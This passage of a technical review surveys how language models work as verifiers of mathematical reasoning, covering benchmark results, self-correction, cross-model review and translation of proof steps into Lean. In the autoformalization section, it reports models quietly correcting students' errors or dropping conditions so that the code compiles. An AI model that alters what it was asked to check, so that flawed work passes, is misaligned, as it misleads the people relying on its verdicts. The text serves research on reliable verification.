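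The team also sorted the failures of the weaker critics by cause. The distilled models, which learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long answers, tended to answer the question instead of judging the solution. o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to assume that the chain was correct without checking it properly. When nearly all the chains are flawed, that assumption is almost always wrong.

All three tests include o1-mini and GPT-4o:

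| Test | What the critic reads | Sound chains or right answers | What earns credit | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Finished solutions, 5 to 9 steps | 35% sound | Naming the first error, or finding none | 61.9 | 87.9 |
| RealCritic | Finished solutions | About 50% right | A right final answer after correction | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| DeltaBench | Long working, 16 sections on average | Few | Listing every flawed section | 30.9 | 19.9 |

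RealCritic's scoring favours strong solvers, which helps explain why o1-mini did well there but not why it did so badly on DeltaBench. Having to list every error on DeltaBench is unlikely to explain o1-mini's poor result, since reasoning-trained models lead on Hard2Verify, where critics must label every step.

Two other differences seem more important. One is the effect of leniency, which hurts a critic little when a third or a half of the solutions are right and a lot when almost none are. The other is that long reasoning is full of false starts and second thoughts, so a critic has to work out which mistakes the solver later abandoned. The annotators found that about two thirds of the solvers' attempts at reflection were useless. Every critic the team tracked did worse as the chains grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000.

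DeepSeek-R1's results on DeltaBench and Hard2Verify give some support to this view. On DeltaBench it barely beat Qwen2.5-32B, by 28.4 to 26.7. On the finished proofs in Hard2Verify it scored 45.4 for error location, nearly three times the score of Qwen2.5-72B. R1 may also have scored low on DeltaBench partly because it was judging chains that it wrote itself.

### How critics fail on Hard2Verify

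By the autumn of 2025, reasoning-trained models had a clear lead on finished proofs. The table gives Pandit and colleagues' results for nine of the 23 prompted models, ranked by their score for locating the first error with the one-number prompt. The step columns come from the separate prompt that asks for a label on every step.

| Verifier | Reasons at length | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Sound chains accepted | First errors located | Balanced F1, location |
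|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 94.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Yes | 94.5 | 61.7 | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 |
| o3 | Yes | 95.1 | 62.3 | 73.8 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 90.3 | 47.6 | 76.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 97.5 | 43.7 | 81.0 | 25.9 | 39.3 |
| Kimi K2 | No | 96.0 | 27.6 | 78.6 | 19.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 91.9 | 36.0 | 88.1 | 15.8 | 26.8 |
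| GPT-4.1 | No | 98.2 | 14.1 | 92.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 96.8 | 15.3 | 42.9 | 10.1 | 16.4 |

Most of the reasoning-trained models beat Kimi K2, a very large open model from Moonshot AI and the best of the models that answer without long reasoning. Qwen3-32B was reasoning-trained but scored below Kimi K2, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 45.3.

As models weaken, the share of incorrect steps they catch falls from nearly 80% towards zero, and the share of correct steps they accept creeps up towards 100%. The second movement is small because even the strong models accept nearly everything that is correct. With the acceptance rate close to 1, balanced F1 is almost entirely a restatement of the catch rate:

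$$\text{Balanced F1} \approx \frac{2\,\text{TNR}}{1 + \text{TNR}}$$

For GPT-4.1's step labels, this gives 24.7, and the published figure is 24.66.

In practice, a weak critic fails by approving wrong steps rather than by guessing, which would move both rates towards the middle. This is probably because a critic accepts a step unless it finds a specific objection. A critic that can't follow the mathematics finds none, and strong solvers write fluent steps that offer no surface clues to their errors.

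Pandit and colleagues examined the mistakes of Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking critic, and repeatedly found that it had accepted unsupported steps. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were equal as polynomials after showing only that they agreed at a single point. The critic approved the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases according to whether a number's whole part was odd or even, then handled only one case. The annotators identified the missing case, but the critic accepted the step. Neither step contains a miscalculation, so a critic can catch these faults only by checking what the step would need in order to be true.

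The F1 scores don't show that a weak critic's rejection can be worth acting on, at least on problems like these, even though its acceptance is almost no evidence that a chain is sound. When its verdicts on whole chains are derived from its step labels, GPT-4.1 accepts 41 of the 42 sound chains and 126 of the 158 flawed ones. Only 25% of the chains it accepts are sound, hardly more than the 21% in the full set. It rejects only 33 chains, but 32 of those are flawed. GPT-5 accepts 46 chains, of which 36 (78%) are sound.

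When the prompt asks for one step number, the results are less consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepts fewer than half of the sound chains, yet locates only a tenth of the errors. Some weak models seem to give a step number whether or not they have found an error.

### Models released in 2026

The newest models in the published tables are from 2024 for ProcessBench and 2025 for Hard2Verify. Neither benchmark's tables include any model released in 2026, so GPT-5's 69.7 reflects the frontier in autumn 2025 and shouldn't be used as an estimate of the frontier now.

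In the later paper *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, GPT-5.4 mini, prompted directly as a judge, caught around 90% of the incorrect steps in Hard2Verify. GPT-5's catch rate on the same measure was 78.7%, but the newer figure pools eight runs under the any-error rule. Eight independent runs that each caught only 25% would also reach 90%. Real runs overlap in the errors they catch, so GPT-5.4 mini must catch well over 25% per run, but the comparison doesn't show whether it or GPT-5 is the better critic in a single run.

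GPT-5.5 had a harder task in the same paper. It judged 16 proofs of research-level statements, in which expert referees had found 24 errors, and it had to both locate each error and describe it correctly. A single run at a high reasoning setting found about 13 of the 24 errors (54%), and roughly a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had reported. Extra runs hardly helped. The test was very small, but the result suggests that a strong critic in 2026 could still miss close to half the errors in proofs at this level.

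### Why reasoning-trained models are better critics

The simplest explanation is that these models are better at mathematics. This fits Pandit and colleagues' ranking of critics, which roughly follows solving ability. But improving a model's mathematics alone can make it a worse critic. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which Alibaba tuned to solve mathematical problems, solves more of them than the general Qwen2.5-72B (67.6% against 64.0%). On ProcessBench, the specialist scored 45.5 and the generalist 61.2. On the Omni-MATH chains, the specialist accepted slightly more of the sound ones but located only 19% of the errors, compared with the generalist's 37%. Among the 7-billion-parameter versions, the specialist scored 19.9 and the generalist 32.6. As with the MetaMath models, training a model to solve problems didn't teach it to look for faults in somebody else's work.

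Longer checking explains part of the gain. The cleanest evidence comes from a test in which Pandit and colleagues changed only the reasoning setting, keeping the weights, training data and prompt the same. Going from low to high raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on step labels by 13 points. Even at the low setting, it was about 37 points ahead of GPT-4.1, but the two models differ in much besides reasoning training, so that training can't account for the whole gap. gpt-oss-120B may also solve the problem better at the high setting, in which case the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of longer checking from that of better mathematics.

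Training could also instil a habit of self-checking, which the model then applies to other people's work. QwQ's critique of the cosine problem looks like an example, but the distilled models in DeltaBench are a reason not to judge by appearance. DeepSeek built them by training existing Qwen models on R1's long answers, so they have the style of long reasoning without the same reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 16.3, against 26.7 for Qwen2.5-32B, and the 14-billion one scored 12.6 against 24.7. They often ignored the request to criticise, so they may do better with a different prompt. Still, learning to produce long working evidently did not teach these models to check someone else's.

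The last possibility is that the critics memorized ProcessBench's public problems during training. Memorized answers can't fully explain o1-mini's score. It named the right step in 568 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH chains, but only 500 of the 759 end in a wrong answer. So it located the error in at least 68 chains whose final answer was right. Remembering the answer wouldn't help with those, though remembering a full solution might.

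Hard2Verify could be used to test the effect of overlap directly. Of its 80 problems, 35 come from sources that appeared in July 2025, after the release of o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, though a few of these problems had already appeared in the 2024 olympiad. If overlap mattered much, those three models should do worse on the 35 than on the other 45, after allowing for difficulty. The published scores don't allow this comparison because they pool all 80 problems. Llama-3.3-70B's fall from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify could be due to overlap, but also to harder problems and stronger solvers.

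An experiment to separate all four explanations would compare two versions of one model, saved before and after its reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Both would criticise the same finished solutions to problems published after their training data ended, to avoid overlap. The later version would also run with its working capped at the earlier version's average length, to measure the effect of length. Each version would then attempt the problems many times, and the comparison would be repeated on those that neither can solve. If the later version still found more errors on those problems with its working capped, better mathematics and longer checking would be poor explanations, and a learned habit of checking would be the best one left.

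## Checking one's own work versus another model's

The simplest verifier to set up is the solver itself, since the user only has to ask it to check its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its first answer without outside feedback. Models struggled to improve their reasoning this way and sometimes ended up with worse answers. Pandit and colleagues cite two papers by Stechly and colleagues, from 2023 and 2024, as evidence of the same difficulty on hard reasoning problems.

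A model can lose accuracy by reviewing its own work even if it has some ability to judge its answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 problems right, and on review it corrects a quarter of its 20 wrong answers but spoils a tenth of its 80 right ones. It gains 5 answers and loses 8, so it finishes with 77. If someone told it which 20 answers were wrong and it still corrected a quarter of them, it would finish with 85. The weakness is in finding the errors, which is also where Tyen and colleagues located it.

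Later work has mostly upheld the finding that models gain little from reviewing a finished answer, but it has overturned the broader idea that they can't correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' own reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models recovered, sometimes by pointing out the mistake and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it.

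### The same error, as the model's own and as the user's

A model that leaves an error standing may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two cases by placing the same error either at the end of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. In one example, where the question is 1 + 1, the model stops without correcting the error when "The answer is 3" is already in its own reply, but corrects it to 2 when the user writes it.

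Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from its own errors and from someone else's, and 1 if it never recovers from its own. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The table gives results on grade-school problems for three models that trained on examples of error correction, along with the blind spot of the model each one started from or was compared with.

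| Model | Right answers, user's error | Right answers, own error | Blind spot | Blind spot without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned on 5,306 examples | 55.6 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.2 | 59.9 | 13.4 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88.9 | 91.6 | −3.1 | 68.9 |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median example in five ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two sets of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without further training, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to.

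These results don't conflict with those of Silver and colleagues, because a model can often recover from its own errors and still recover more often from the user's. The experiment doesn't ask the model to review anything, so it measures unprompted correction, and it scores the final answer rather than the location of the error. Moving the error into the user's message also gives the model a new turn, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of the two changes.

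The largest caveat is that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made themselves when Tsui presented those errors as the user's. They probably missed the rest because they didn't know better. Pasting a solution into a new conversation as somebody else's work is easy and will catch a few errors, but it doesn't make the model an independent verifier.

Correcting one's own errors also seems to be a different skill from criticising another model's. The distilled models in the table recover well from their own errors, but DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models were worse critics on DeltaBench than ordinary Qwen models.

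### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to compare a solver's checks of its own work with another model's checks. Verifier gain is the precision of the verifier's acceptances (the share that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a solver gets 500 of 1,000 solutions right, and a verifier accepts 450 (90%) of those. If its false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong solutions it accepts) is 20%, it also accepts 100 wrong solutions, so its precision is 450 out of 550 (82%) and the gain is 32 percentage points. At a false-acceptance rate of 50%, precision falls to 64% and the gain to 14 points. At 90%, the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and the gain is zero.

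The gain also depends on how often the solver is wrong. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same two verifiers add only about 8 and 4 points.

Lu and colleagues compared these predicted gains with those measured from actual resampling on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predictions tracked the measurements, more closely at ten attempts than at three. But the prediction is an upper limit when some problems are harder than others. In the extreme case, a solver with 50% accuracy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Resampling then leaves its accuracy at 50%, whatever the predicted gain, because all its solutions to the unsolved problems are wrong.

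### Results from 37 models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 21 with post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) and 16 without. The nine benchmarks cover two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense, and science and social-science knowledge. They prompted each verifier to act as a teacher checking a student's answer, and it wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". They sorted the pairings of solver and verifier by whether the two were the same model, different models from the same family, or models from different families.

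Gains from verification were smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger when they judged those of another model in the same family, and largest across families. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking their own work. They accepted more wrong solutions than weaker models did when judging their own or their family's work, but slightly fewer when judging other families' work. The older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained something from self-verification, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing. Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35.4% on average, but it reduced their gain from checking themselves and increased their gain from checking other families.

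The study then measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts to vectors and averaging their cosine similarity over all problems. Among 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions and gains were smaller when the solver and verifier were more similar. Among 24 same-family pairs, false acceptances also rose with similarity, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

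Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a verifier favours reasoning that resembles its own, as people do. The prompt attributes the solution to a student, so any such favour must come from the content. The other is that the strongest models already check their work while solving. The team searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the errors left in the finished solution are the ones the solver's checking missed, and the same model will probably miss them again.

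The second explanation is plausible, but a keyword search is rough evidence for it. A single "wait" anywhere in a long output counts as self-checking, even if the model then checked nothing. The comparison between families also doesn't prove that checking causes the lower gain, because Qwen3 and DeepSeek differ from the older models in many other ways.

A third possible explanation for part of the advantage of cross-family verification is that the checking is easier. A strong model that checks its own work has few wrong answers to remove, and the errors are hard to see. When it checks models from other families, many of them are weaker. Separating this effect from any benefit of using a different family would take pairs of equally accurate models.

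Some of the cross-family pairs share an ancestor, because all four DeepSeek models are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Lu and colleagues treat a raw model and its post-trained version as separate families. This overlap would tend to make their results understate the benefit of an unrelated verifier.

These results all concern accept-or-reject verdicts on the solver's answer. A verifier could produce a large gain by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading any of the solver's steps. The experiment does not directly test whether a verifier from a different model family than the solver is better at locating the first error.

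### Self-checking step by step

Hard2Verify (Pandit et al.) gives some step-level evidence by breaking down how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled steps according to which of the three wrote the solution. Gemini accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.09% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied least. Claude accepted nearly every correct step, whoever wrote it, but it was a weak verifier and could not find the errors in the stronger models' solutions.

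Gemini was worse at catching incorrect steps in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. Pandit and colleagues connect this with the earlier findings on self-correction and conclude that GPT-5 is the more reliable critic of its own work. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may simply be harder to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-5 catches 85% of the errors in its own solutions and 70% of those in Gemini's, while Gemini catches 80% of the errors in GPT-5's solutions and 65% of those in its own. Both models do 15 points worse on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini has no special trouble with its own work. If Gemini caught only 50% of its own errors, the gap would be 30 points, and the extra 15 would suggest that it has particular trouble catching its own errors.

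Gemini's higher acceptance rate on its own correct steps is better evidence of self-preference, though it too could mean that Gemini's steps are easier to follow. Pandit and colleagues did not report first-error location separately for each model that wrote the reasoning.

### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of solver strength more directly. To compare solvers fairly, they measured catch rates only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate was much lower on a strong solver's mistakes, and nearly all verifiers showed the same pattern in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Verifiers accepted correct solutions only slightly more often when the solver was stronger. They also accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but their catch rates showed no steady trend with difficulty.

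Verification helps middling solvers most, because a very weak solver produces few correct solutions to keep and a strong solver's mistakes get past the verifier. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B, an open Google model, was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

A stronger verifier doesn't always restore the lost catch rate. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the solvers got stronger, and also on the easiest and hardest problems. In those cases, neither verifier added much. Both models date from 2024, and a current reasoning-trained verifier would presumably catch more errors. But a catch rate measured on a weak solver's chains should still overstate how well the verifier does on a strong solver's.

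### Blind spots shared between laboratories

Using another developer's model helps only if it misses different errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure* measures such overlap on GPQA by drawing five answers per question from each model.

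The score in that 2026 paper is the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. A similar ratio works for verifiers, with the number of errors that both miss divided by the number that at least one misses.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which cites Kim and colleagues, gives the counts needed to calculate this ratio. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of Korean code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Gemini models. Claude and GPT-5.4 each reviewed everything once. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Of the 115 errors that at least one of them missed, both missed 65, or 57%. If their misses were independent, this would be about 43%. Some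 of the excess must come from errors that are hard for any reviewer, so this is weak evidence that the models share a blind spot.

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors (56.7%), against 64 (42.7%) for two Claude reviews. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. In single reviews, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32 and Claude 28.6, but this difference was not significant either.

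Song's study is a single-author preprint that tested reviewers on planted errors. A program decided which errors each review had found, and nobody audited its decisions by hand. Song couldn't check the Claude records against raw model output, and the headline comparison uses the best of Claude's three runs. The outside reviewers also raised a distinctive false alarm, often claiming that a tool or feature mentioned in the text did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from their training data.

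Small models show even more overlap on another task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimates, rough numerical answers to questions that nobody can look up quickly. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591. With correlation *r*, the average of *N* estimates is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones, so 30 estimates are worth 1.65. Repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.1. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than unrelated ones, contrary to what the family results on verification might suggest. Guessing a quantity is far from checking a proof, but the calculation shows how quickly a panel of similar reviewers stops adding information.

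### Choosing a verifier

When choosing a model to check another's work, strength should come before independence. In Song's test, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0, which was lower than Claude's score when reviewing its own work, though the difference was not significant. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a similar limit for a method that uses a second model's disagreement to flag wrong answers. The method worked when the two models were the same size but from different families. But on a set of trivia questions where the second model was only one point more accurate than the first, it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42.

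Among models of roughly equal strength, the better reviewer is one from another developer, whose solutions look least like the solver's. If only the solver's own model is available, it is better to start a new session and present the solution as someone else's. Asking for another review in the same session is a poor substitute, since repeated review was the only condition in Song's data that did significantly worse than a single review in a new session. If the budget allows two reviews, getting one from each of two strong models is a reasonable default.

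The final choice should be based on a test with chains from the solver in question, because catch rates depend so much on which model wrote them. The table shows an invented test of three candidates on 100 sound and 100 flawed chains.

| Candidate | Sound chains accepted | Flawed chains accepted | Gain | First errors located | Balanced F1, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's own model, new session | 95 | 60 | 11 | 32 | 48 |
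| Equally strong model, other developer | 88 | 40 | 19 | 30 | 45 |
| Weaker model, other developer | 95 | 75 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

The second candidate lets through the fewest flawed chains, so it is the best choice for discarding bad solutions. The first is slightly better at naming the faulty step, so it suits someone who has to tell an author which step to repair. That person could also run both and compare the steps they name.

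## Translating steps into code or formal logic

Several systems translate the steps of a chain of reasoning into code or formal logic and have a program check them. Researchers call the translation autoformalization when its target is a formal language such as Lean. The program calculates reliably, and its verdict on a translated step doesn't depend on the opinion of a second model, which could overlook the same error as the first. But a model usually writes the translation, and many of the mistakes occur at that stage.

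### What each tool can check

SymPy, a Python library for algebra and arithmetic, can check calculations. In the pencil chain, it would reject 2 × 10 = 30 in step 2 and 72 + 30 = 112 in step 5, but accept 30 × 1 = 30 in step 4. It does not check whether the solver multiplied the right quantities. Most of the failed solutions in *Detection Is Not Enough* contained no false equation, so SymPy would find no error in them.

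Z3 is a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a list of logical statements and looks for a way to make all of them true. To check whether a claim follows from some facts, a system gives Z3 the facts and the negation of the claim. If these can't all be true at once, the claim follows. This method suits arguments from explicit rules, such as those about whether somebody qualifies for a benefit.

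In Lean, a proof assistant, a user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if it is valid. Lean covers far more mathematics than the other two, largely because its users maintain mathlib, a big library of definitions and theorems. Systems usually pair Lean with a prover, a model that writes Lean proofs. Algebra and number theory translate fairly well into Lean, while geometry and combinatorics are harder to express.

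Both SymPy and Lean could refute the false identity in the cosine chain from a single value, such as θ = 0.

### Checking something other than the step

Suppose a proof reads "n is divisible by 6, so n is divisible by 9, so n is even". Both inferences are false, since 6 is not divisible by 9, and 9 is divisible by 9 but odd. A prover that receives only "if n is divisible by 6, then n is even" will still succeed, because that statement is true. It finds its own route from the first claim to the last, so its success is no evidence for the written steps between them. Wang and colleagues, whose FaithSieve system splits proof steps into smaller inferences, call this a locality mismatch.

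Checking one step at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prover given every earlier fact for the second inference can use divisibility by 6 again instead of divisibility by 9. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes a pipeline that gives each step only the earlier steps it depends on, much like the premise links of Mukherjee and colleagues. When the pipeline supplied all previous steps instead, weaker models sometimes wrote more Lean code that compiled, but the logical structure of the formal proof was often inconsistent.

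A false assumption does even more damage. If 2 × 10 = 30 is among the assumptions, Lean can prove that 72 + 30 = 112, or anything else, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Later verdicts are therefore meaningful only if the system keeps refuted steps out of the assumptions.

The translation can also change the claim. Suppose a solver writes "x² = 9, so x = 3", which is false because x could be −3. If the translation reverses the implication, Lean proves "if x = 3, then x² = 9", and the false step passes. Dropping a hypothesis can make a sound step fail. "x is positive, so √(x²) = x" is true, but without the first clause it fails at x = −1, so Lean can refute the translation. The wrong number type can also change a result. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so (3 − 5) + 5 comes to 5 instead of 3 unless the translation declares the numbers as integers.

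Even published test sets contain translation errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviews the formal versions of a widely used set of mathematics problems. Some of these versions leave out part of the problem, some add assumptions that make the proof easier, and some cover only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

Translation is least reliable on incorrect steps, the ones that matter most for finding errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (2%), against 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In twelve of the unfaithful translations, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. Lean would not compile the mistaken statement, so the repair loop edited it until it compiled, which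 corrected the student's error. This happened even though the prompt had told the model to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong. *Sage* (2026) cites earlier work which found that pipelines guided only by Lean's type-checker similarly tend to drop mathematical conditions to get code that compiles.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested for silent repairs by altering proofs. In their example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the altered version says 2x = 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so the step fails in Lean. The researchers made 2,637 edits, changing a number or symbol or deleting the justification for a step, and gave the edited versions to seven models. The models rarely kept the edits to proofs and often restored the original. Four of the seven are provers trained to find a proof of a given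 statement, so repairing a bad argument is close to what their training rewarded.

### How FaithSieve works

FaithSieve aims to keep each formal check local and each translation faithful. It relies mainly on a language model and uses SymPy and Lean to check a few selected claims. The proof about divisibility by 6 and 9 can illustrate the stages.

A model splits each numbered step into smaller inferences and is told not to correct anything. It then arranges the proof as a tree of states. Each state lists the facts available at that point and the goal still to prove, and each transition between states is one inference. The example starts with the fact "6 divides n" and the goal "n is even", and its first transition adds the fact "9 divides n". A split into cases creates one new state per case. The olympiad proofs in Wang and colleagues' tests average about 16 transitions.

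Formal checks take a lot of compute, so the model first gives every transition a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system selects the earliest transition that scores above 0.6 and up to six before it, because an error may become obvious only after later steps have used it. On the olympiad proofs, this search sent 32% of the transitions for closer checking. In an audit of 50 proofs, it flagged only 65% of the transitions that a human reviewer considered faulty, but the transitions it selected included the first error in 23 of the 25 flawed proofs.

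The system turns each selected transition into one or more obligations, which are statements that must hold for the inference to be sound. Their form depends on the type of transition. For a case split, the obligation is that the cases cover every possibility. For a proposed example, it is that the example has the property the solver claims. A transition that introduces a new fact and also changes the goal produces two obligations, so that nothing relies on the new fact before it has been checked. In the example, the first obligation is "if 6 divides n, then 9 divides n".

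SymPy checks obligations that contain only numbers. It passes 3 + 4 = 7, refutes 1² + 2² = 7, and returns "inconclusive" for anything with a variable. For the rest, a model writes a Lean statement, repairs it until it compiles, and submits it for a check of its meaning. If the statement passes, a prover has ten minutes to prove the claim if the transition looked sound, or to prove the negation or find a counterexample if it looked wrong. In this example, n = 6 refutes the claim.

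The system maps the results back to the original numbered steps and returns the earliest one with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, a model uses all the evidence to either accept the proof or name a risky step.

The check of meaning produces the faithfulness score:

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

Premise fidelity, $S_{\text{prem}}$, is the average mark for how well the Lean statement preserves each assumption, and conclusion fidelity, $S_{\text{conc}}$, does the same for each part of the conclusion. Each assumption or part of the conclusion gets 1 if the statement preserves it exactly, 0.5 if a side condition is missing, and 0 if it is absent or contradicted. The holistic score, $S_{\text{hol}}$, is the average of five marks for whether the statement tests the same inference, concerns the same objects, has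 the same direction, keeps assumptions and conclusions in the same roles, and says anything substantial.

Suppose an obligation has two assumptions, and the Lean statement preserves one exactly but leaves a side condition out of the other. Premise fidelity is then 0.75. If the conclusion matches exactly and the holistic score is 0.8, the result is

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 1} \times 0.8 = 0.866 \times 0.8 = 0.69 .$$

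A statement that scored 0 for direction and full marks for everything else would get 0.8 overall, even though it might be the converse of the claim. The system therefore sets separate minimum scores for direction, logical roles and the conclusion.

A model assigns all these marks, so this stage depends on a model's opinion. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements from earlier runs and judged 115 faithful. The check had accepted 105 of the faithful statements, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones, including six that were vacuous or trivial. So 89% of the statements it accepted were faithful, compared with 85% if it had accepted everything.

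Wang and colleagues print several Lean statements from real runs. In one example, a proof concludes that a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and Lean proved that a is not 4/3. They write that the equations give 30a = 24, so a = 4/5. But adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. SymPy would have caught this mistake in their explanation. The Lean proof is still correct because it shows only that a is not 4/3.

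### Results, ablations and costs

Wang and colleagues built two datasets of proofs written by GPT-4o. ProofLoc-Olympiad covers 350 problems in algebra and number theory, and ProofLoc-University covers 200 textbook problems from six fields, such as topology and real analysis. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each flawed proof. In the table, exact accuracy is the share of proofs for which the verifier identifies the step with the first error, or correctly finds no error. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

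| Dataset | Verifier | Exact accuracy | Sound proofs accepted | First errors located | Balanced F1, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4, judging directly | 72.3 | 120 of 153 | 133 of 197 | 72.6 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 139 of 153 | 146 of 197 | 81.6 |
| University | GPT-5.4, judging directly | 75.0 | 108 of 130 | 42 of 70 | 69.7 |
| University | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 84.5 | 121 of 130 | 48 of 70 | 79.0 |

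FaithSieve was no better than GPT-5.4 alone at noticing that an olympiad proof was flawed, as both rejected 189 of the 197. Overall, it judged 32 more proofs correctly, 19 by accepting sound proofs that GPT-5.4 alone had rejected and 13 by identifying the faulty step. On the university proofs, it accepted 13 more sound ones and located six more errors. It mainly helped by removing false alarms, which makes sense because a proof of a disputed claim is a good reason to drop an objection.

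A verifier that accepted every proof in ProofLoc-University would have an exact accuracy of 65.0, since 65% of the proofs are sound. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, scored 61.0 when it judged the proofs directly and 69.5 as part of FaithSieve.

One important weakness of the baseline is that Wang and colleagues limited the direct judge to 64 output tokens and told it to reply with only "correct" or a step number, so it had no room to write out a check. Longer reasoning alone raised the scores of both gpt-oss models on Hard2Verify by more than FaithSieve added here. Five combined direct judgments and a panel of two critics and an adjudicator both scored only 76.0 on the university proofs. The closest test with equal compute used Qwen3.5-9B, with its long reasoning switched off, on 200 chains from BIG-Bench Mistake. FaithSieve scored 61.0, 241 combined judgments scored 51.0, and the better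 of two elaborate critic systems scored 55.5. Nobody seems to have given GPT-5.4 comparable compute to reason about the proof at length.

In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as the direct judge.

The team also removed parts of the system in turn and measured exact accuracy on the olympiad proofs.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
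|---|---|---|
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| Tree of states only, with no review of single transitions | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| Review of transitions in words, no SymPy or Lean | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Direct judge | 72.3 | 53.7 |
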